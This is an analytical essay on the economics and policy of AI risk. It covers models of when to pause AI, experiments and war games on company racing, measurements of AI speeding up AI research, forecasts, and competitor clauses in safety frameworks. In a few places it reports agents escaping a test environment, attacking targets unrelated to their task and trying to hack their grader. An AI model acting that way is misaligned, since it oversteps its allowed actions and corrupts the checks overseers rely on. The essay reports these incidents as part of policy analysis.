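The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with income instead of lifespan. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises economic growth to a rate *g* of 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society decides how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

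δ × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so *v* is about 6. If δ is 1%, a year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should never start. Jones made up both values of δ to show how sharply the answer can change.

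As people grow richer they value their lives more, so *v* rises. When δ is 1%, they should stop once *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
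|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings 10% growth, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption immediately. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because the benefit of longer life is not capped the way the benefit of extra income is. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, so it matters whether less dangerous systems could deliver the same medical gains.

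Jones leaves out the possibility that risk falls while society waits, and acknowledges that waiting may be best until nobody can reduce the risk further. So a limit of 29% is the point at which having AI beats never having it, and is little help in deciding whether to have it this year. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the pause, and the corrected version shows that pausing is optimal in some cases.

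### Adopting a technology slowly in order to learn about it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the main reason to wait is to learn whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy in their model can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In the main example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

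Let *N* be what a sector would produce with the new technology and *O* what it would produce with the old one. In the main example, the sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1) × *N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck when that happens. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the future output of the old technology plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. *D* is the damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

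Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, *g*ₒ at 2% and η at one half, and let the damage range from one to five times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the potential damage grows too, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This applies mainly to the dangerous sectors. The formula implies that the safest sector should switch after about 9 years at the higher growth rate, compared with about 18 at the lower one. Where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth always favors faster adoption.

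Companies switch too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. The model therefore bears more directly on outside intervention than those of Jones and Bostrom, who ask what would be best for everyone but not why companies would choose differently. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology can correct the timing if the government sets it in each sector to equal the expected damage to outsiders. A single tax rate would delay the switch in every sector but could not change which sectors switch first. The order matters when a harmful use is also profitable, as disinformation may be for a social media company. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could then help.

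Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to frontier AI. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, which rules out growth like Jones's 10%. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if people learn by using the technology, trying it in a few sectors may be better than waiting. The problem is greater for frontier AI, because people may learn little about how a more capable system would behave during a year in which nobody builds one.

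### Would extra time make AI safer?

Amodei thinks this difficulty was decisive in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or hacking, so researchers would have had little to study. Amodei compares it to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have these abilities and sometimes misuse them, so Amodei thinks researchers could now use extra time well.

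Bostrom also thinks time for safety work is more valuable once researchers have an AGI system to study. One version of the 2026 model includes a "safety windfall" after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. During this period, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, which together nearly halve it. If AGI is five years away and today's risk of 20% falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months, just before deployment. But if society could also choose how fast to approach AGI, the best strategy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," would be to hurry and deploy 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

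Amodei, by contrast, wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability. The disagreement depends partly on whether developers could safely contain a finished system while they studied it, and the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment gives reason to doubt that they could. It also depends on whether anyone would stop at the last moment. Bostrom notes that the leading company is now only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long without losing its lead. He also assumed the rates of safety progress, which nobody has measured.

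One objection to Amodei's argument about 2023 is that it could justify putting off a slowdown forever. In 2029, someone could also compare the models of 2026 to bacteria. The answer has to be that current models already show the faults that would make later ones dangerous. Amodei points to the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, which attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. A second objection is that extra time has uses besides research on models. Acemoglu and Lensman mention identifying dangers and writing suitable rules, and Amodei also wants time for public debate. Governments could have started on these in 2023, however weak the models were.

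Others doubt that the proposed slowdown is long enough to matter. Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI. Its promised 14-day wait after each generation would then gain 84 days. By the break-even figure above, an 84-day delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.09 points to break even, but it leaves little time for research. On the same assumption, the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei favors would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he says would help.

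### Would progress pile up during a pause?

Häggström's estimate also assumes that no unused capacity builds up during the wait. Bostrom lists such a buildup among the ways a pause could backfire. If companies stop training larger models while chips and methods keep improving, they will be able to make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Suppose these improvements would let companies double the effective computing power of their training runs every year. After a two-year pause, the next model could use four times as much as the last one, and society would have had no chance to find the faults of the model in between and adapt to it. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

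None of the models above includes this effect, but it is easy to add to Bostrom's formula as a lower rate of safety progress. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year but the pile-up adds most of that back, the risk falls by only 3% a year. At an initial risk of 20%, the best wait then drops from 8 months to zero. With the actual death rate of 0.76%, the best wait is still about three years.

Supporters of delay can reply that the leap would only take AI to roughly where it would have been without the pause, and that safety researchers would have had two more years to prepare. The damage comes from the missing intermediate steps, which a regulator could restore by letting companies scale up in stages when the pause ends. Pacing avoids more of the problem, since companies would keep training models of intermediate power. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training,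 although they would still want many to serve customers.

Methods are harder to restrict than chips, because researchers can develop many of them in small experiments that an inspector would struggle to notice. A 14-day wait has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a company could spend it preparing experiments to run afterwards. The objection is therefore most serious for a long pause that restricts only large training runs. A pause of a few months lets less accumulate, but it also gives safety researchers less time to work.

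## Experiments and war games on racing

The models above assume that competitors cut corners when it pays, and experiments can test whether people do. In the closest test so far, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of strangers run rival technology companies in an online game. Both of their main preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make players more careful, and players who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more reckless in the race. The paper's better-known findings, that players copy an unsafe rival and take more risks when they fall behind, come from later analyses of the same data.

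### How people played the race

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race lasted nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

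At the end of the game, a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk times the share of rounds they had played unsafely. If the maximum risk was 60%, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind kept the points from each round, no matter how unsafely they had played.

The table gives the expected total for players who make the same choice every round, followed by how often real players chose Unsafe from the second round on.

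| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would do far worse than two who always chose Safe, but real players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a strategy model to the game, and the version with little random behavior predicts that unsafe play almost disappears at 90%.

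Part of the reason may be that a player could gain a lot by being unsafe only once. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize. If the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries a 10% chance of losing everything and gives an expected total of 99 points. If the maximum is 60%, the chance is about 7% and the expected total is 103. Staying safe gives an expected total of 59, so the higher maximum hardly changes the incentive to make one unsafe move.

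The 64% in the first row is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The simple comparison between groups also treats the two players in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for pairing, nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

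This is somewhat discouraging for policies, such as liability, that rely on making carelessness costlier for the company responsible. However, the cost in the game was a single lottery after the race ended. A regulator who inspected work during the race, or disqualified a player who broke the rules, would change something other than that cost.

### Copying a rival, and falling behind

In the main regressions, which cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if a rival had done so in the previous round. In the simplest regression that includes earlier moves, a rival's unsafe choice is associated with 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.863), which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the two fullest regressions, the odds are 1.9 and 1.8 times as high (coefficients of 0.640 and 0.607), and *p*, the probability of a result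 at least this strong if there were no real association, is 0.002 or less.

There is good reason to believe players influenced each other, because the software paired strangers at random and they had no particular reason to behave alike before they met. It is harder to show that they copied their rival's last move in particular, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race. In the regression the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and just misses significance (*p* = 0.057).

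The evidence on falling behind is shakier than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, being one step further ahead has a coefficient of −0.296, which lowers the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But that figure applies only after a round in which both players were safe. Adding up the regression's other coefficients gives the association after each kind of round:

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead |
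|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 |

After a round in which the player had been unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The first figure is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the regression omits the player's first-round behavior. A simpler regression, which averages over all four situations, gives +0.106.

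Fernández Domingos and Han could fairly answer that players gain a lead by making unsafe moves. People inclined to take risks therefore tend to end up in front, which could hide a real tendency for a lead to make a given person more careful. Including the first-round choice removes some, though probably not all, of this distortion, which may be why the coefficient then grows.

Even if players who fell behind did take more risks, the rules gave them a reason that real companies may not have. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so an unsafe player who never caught up lost nothing by taking risks, while the leader endangered a likely prize with every unsafe move. In reality, if the AI of a company in third place escapes, that company and everyone else still have to deal with the damage. The difference in risk-taking might therefore be smaller in a game where losers could have accidents too.

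All of these findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose the analyses after seeing that their original predictions had failed. There were several possible influences to test and several ways to combine them, so some will look significant by chance. In the main regressions, the link with a rival's last move is strong enough to survive a strict correction for this. The link with falling behind (*p* = 0.048) would not survive it even if the researchers had tested only one other hypothesis. A new experiment with both results predicted in advance would provide much stronger evidence.

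### The missing comparison

The experiment also didn't vary competition. Every player had one rival and the same 100-point prize, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. Because nobody played alone, against more rivals or for a smaller prize, it is impossible to tell how much of the unsafe play came from the race. Some of it may have come from the round-by-round earnings, since an unsafe move always paid 1.4 points more than a safe one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the competitive structure was fixed, yet they recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, which may be right but is based mostly on theory.

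Speed also worked differently than in most models of AI races. A roll of virtual dice decided when the game ended, so moving faster could help a player win but could not end the game sooner. The game put no outsiders at risk. Players might have been more careful if other people's lives had been at stake instead of their own £2, or less careful because the harm would fall on someone else. The experiment can't show which is more likely, although the case for intervention depends heavily on harm to outsiders.

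Older research on contests does vary the competition. According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people in tournament experiments often take bigger risks when more of the reward goes to the winner, when they are unlikely to win, and when risk-taking improves their performance relative to others. The first result supports the idea that a large prize encourages recklessness. The second is arguably better evidence than the AI race experiment that laggards gamble. But the size of these effects depends on the contest's rules, the person's gender, and whether they have won or lost before.

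Most of these contests also lack the central feature of an AI race, which is that the risky choice both speeds up progress and adds to a danger that builds over time. Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment is one of the few in which people race over repeated rounds under uncertainty.

### AI systems as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same race. They also extended it to groups of three, four and five, which partly tests the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. They found no general pattern. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the effect of being ahead or behind varied with the model and the personality described in its instructions.

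Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the score and the state of the race. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of where the players stood or miscalculated the expected payoff. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two choices, could change how they played even though the game was the same. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could also be responding to different things. These results are therefore weak evidence of what executives would do, and would be even if a model's average matched a human average.

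### Has anyone tested a regulator?

Fernández Domingos and Han did not test monitoring, liability or coordinated slowdowns, but they include all three among the extensions they propose for future experiments. The closest work to such experiments uses language models or equations instead of human players.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play developers, regulators and users. The models tended to be less trusting and less cooperative than game theory predicts, and the results depended on which model played. Designing a regulator around these results would be unwise, given how sensitive the players in the race game were to wording.

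*Trust or Check?* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which users decide whether to keep checking on developers, which takes resources. The model settles into one of three states: users avoid unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. The last state occurs when the penalty for unsafe work is larger than the extra cost of safety and users still have the resources to check occasionally.

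In a short race, as in Han and colleagues' model, the penalty would also have to put the prize at risk. In the game with human players, a player who always plays unsafe against a rival who always plays safe gains about 63 points over nine rounds, before any setbacks, and 50 of those points come from taking the rival's half of the prize.

Testing this with people would not be difficult. Some pairs could play the existing game, others could face a known chance of disqualification for unsafe moves, and others could sign an agreement before the first round, with or without a penalty for breaking it. Comparing the agreements with and without a penalty would address whether competitors can keep a promise that nobody enforces, one of the main disputes about AI policy.

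### War games

War games are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, typically has four teams playing governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A session takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Teams can negotiate, change their minds and respond to surprises, none of which the two-button experiment allows.

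*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the experiences of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilize the simulated world. International agreements emerged repeatedly but were hard to keep robust. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of AI development. The agreements emerged even though none should form in a simple collective-action problem, but their fragility supports the argument that somebody has to enforce them.

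But the game can't show how often real agreements would form or fail. The designers decided how racing affects risk, so a disaster after a race partly reflects their assumptions. The evidence consists of what facilitators noticed, and there was no comparison group playing without a race. The setting could make cooperation look easier than it is, because people at one table can bargain more easily than governments that distrust each other. It could also make cooperation look harder, because players can take catastrophic risks without facing real consequences. The format seems to matter too. Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that a shorter version "just doesn't work," and the creators find the board game more instructive than their online version.

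Other exercises start after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that the research organization RAND ran four times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Many also noted that most relevant expertise was in private companies, and they wanted a response plan that the government did not have.

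Four two-hour sessions are too few to compare policies, and Smith and colleagues won't judge which are best until they have many more runs. However, governments were similarly dependent on companies in RAND's exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

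An opponent of intervention could take this as a warning about how governments would use new powers over AI. Shamir and colleagues instead recommend regular channels for information and international arrangements that can start quickly, with public funding and government contracts as leverage over developers. Their exercises support preparing such tools early more than they support any particular limit on the pace of development, because the players faced the crisis after the AI had been built.

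## Measurements and forecasts of how short the race is

How early governments need to prepare depends on when a company could win the decisive prize. If that is three years away, the short-race results apply and companies have strong reasons to cut corners. Today's customers matter about as much as the prize if it is thirty years away, and governments have time to learn. The best evidence on timing comes from attempts to measure how much AI already contributes to AI research. AI contributes a lot, but estimates of how much faster progress has become vary widely, and outsiders cannot see most of the data behind the best-known estimate.

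### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither figure measures research progress. The share of code shows only who wrote it, and engineers were still directing and reviewing the work. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

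Even a real eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% as long, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time, research would still go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report of a study which found that coding agents elsewhere also produced more code but not more finished software.

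Some of Anthropic's other tests are closer to research. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. However, Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance, and Claude still lags furthest behind people in choosing goals.

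To test its models' judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen poorly and asked the models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, Claude's suggestions would be preferred more than half the time only if researchers chose poorly in over two-thirds of their decisions.

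Anthropic also had a commercial reason to impress people. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these figures (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Measurements by outsiders are therefore especially valuable.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The nonprofit METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then gives each AI model six tries at every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

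probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI works alone for two hours. It usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. At the more recent rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year.

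The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. At the recent pace, an error that large equals about five months of progress, so it would barely change a forecast.

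Equal multiples in time horizon do not mean equal gains in ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Much of the jump from 4 to 90 minutes therefore required little improvement. The next jump, from 90 minutes to 12 hours, was a smaller multiple but may have been a larger improvement.

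A more serious doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real research, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

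Data from working researchers support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extends METR's trend to September 2026 and gets a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI's measurements of its own agents at work imply about 12 minutes, meaning that the agents fail at one in five tasks of that length. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents also completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Length seems to be a poor guide to difficulty in real work. For anyone hoping to automate research, the failures on short tasks may be the bigger problem, because people have to keep checking the results.

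### Has progress itself sped up?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and they guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

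The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This would matter for forecasts because a gain from automated research might compound, while a jump from building a larger model need not happen again.

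The public cannot tell how short the race is, partly because of competition. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

The finding surprised informed people. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Despite the fast progress, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, although the models may already have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

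OpenAI draws a more cautious conclusion from similar changes in its own work. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it expects overall progress to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments have risen.

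### Why automated research could take off or stall

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each supplied half of past growth, for example, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally,

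pace of discovery = √(research labor × compute for experiments)

so tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, ends up with a speedup in labor of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Whether such gains compound depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI supplies more research labor, but each further improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose that every doubling of AI capability doubles the supply of research labor, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months the first three doublings would take.

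| Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Only labor matters | Labor and experiments matter equally, with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12, 7, 4 | 12, 10, 9 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 7 | 12, 13, 14 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 19 | 12, 21, 38 |

In the middle row, progress accelerates if only labor matters and slows if researchers also need experiments. Companies keep buying chips, which would shorten all these times. Still, the example shows why a cap on research compute might restrain even a company with unlimited automated labor.

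Nobody has published good measurements of either effect at a frontier company. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis. Anthropic lists chip and electricity shortages among the things that could stall progress. It also concedes that scaling up current methods may not produce good research judgment. But it argues that this might matter less than it seems, since most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

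### Forecasts in late 2026

The shortest forecasts come from people who expect these gains to compound. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

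In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and perhaps in 2027. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "minimal AGI," roughly AI that can do the thinking an ordinary person can, would arrive before 2028.

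These forecasts are not fully independent. Patel's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues both rely on METR's findings at Anthropic, so an error in those findings would affect both. Some of the forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress before. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. That error is too small to turn a prediction of years into one of decades.

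*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate between Kokotajlo and the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait. Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. They agreed that the gap between them is not huge and that either probability calls for a serious plan.

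Two other critics, the AI ethics researchers Gebru and Bender, dismiss the whole discussion as company hype in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"). They attribute the summer's hacking incidents to poor security and argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Their argument is a good reason to hold companies liable for what their systems do, but it isn't evidence about how fast those systems are improving.

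The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' poor performance on METR's open-ended tasks was no surprise. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades because people and institutions adopt even powerful tools slowly. But AI companies adopt their own tools almost at once, so research could speed up sharply within a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Those companies would then wait longer for much of the reward for winning the race.

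### A rough test of the prize against revenue

OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September 2026, and Fortune reported in December that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. If the valuation is used as an estimate of what winning the race is worth, dividing it by the years needed to win gives a rough test of whether the race is short.

| Years until the prize is won | Prize per year | Compared with annual revenue |
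|---|---|---|
| 3 (Patel's latest date for superintelligence) | $467 billion | 9.3 times |
| 14 (Erdil's median for full automation) | $100 billion | 2 times |
| 30 | $47 billion | 0.9 times |

With the same prize, a 3-year race counts as short and a 30-year race as long, but only barely. Even spread over 30 years, the prize adds almost as much per year as current sales.

The test is crude. Revenue overstates what a company gains each year because it ignores costs, but revenue is also likely to grow. If it doubled every year, it would average $117 billion over three years, and the prize would be worth only 4 times as much per year. The valuation is also a poor measure of the prize. It is too high because it includes the expected profits of the ordinary business, and too low because it allows for the chance that OpenAI loses. Anthropic's valuation is nearly as high as OpenAI's, so unless investors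 expected a winner to take far more than either sum, they were probably betting that both companies would prosper, not that one would take everything.

Companies also act on what they expect, so those that believe the short forecasts may cut corners to win even if the skeptics are right about the technology. A company that gave a 20% chance to the 3-year race and 80% to the 30-year race would expect a prize of about $131 billion a year, or 2.6 times current revenue. The skeptics' case is therefore weaker evidence that companies won't race than that a race would do less damage.

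## How AI companies have behaved under competition

AI companies' rules and conduct offer some evidence that a large prize within reach makes them cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety policies that let a rival's behavior affect their own precautions, and when warned about poor monitoring, OpenAI executives reportedly said that the models had to come out on time. But companies have also withheld products and halted training to their own disadvantage, and most known lapses have plausible explanations that don't involve rivals.

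### Competitor clauses in safety policies

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. Companies write these documents themselves and can change them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model with High abilities needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical abilities also needs them during development. However, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but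 if every company had the same clause, each would only need to be more protective than the most careless one. The clause's existence doesn't show that OpenAI has ever used it.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers rivals as part of its ordinary decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, rather than under a separate clause. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may also accept a level of security because it matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these passages don't require Google to announce that a rival's conduct affected its decision, or to remain stricter than the rival.

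This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose two companies sell models that could help attackers, and the yearly chance of a serious attack is 11% if neither has safeguards, 10% if only one does and 2% if both do. Adding safeguards reduces the risk by eight points if the other company already has them, but by only one point if it doesn't. When neither has them, each can truthfully say that adding its own would achieve little, and the risk stays at 11%. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly described security as a collective-action problem in which one company's measures lose much of their value if others don't adopt them.

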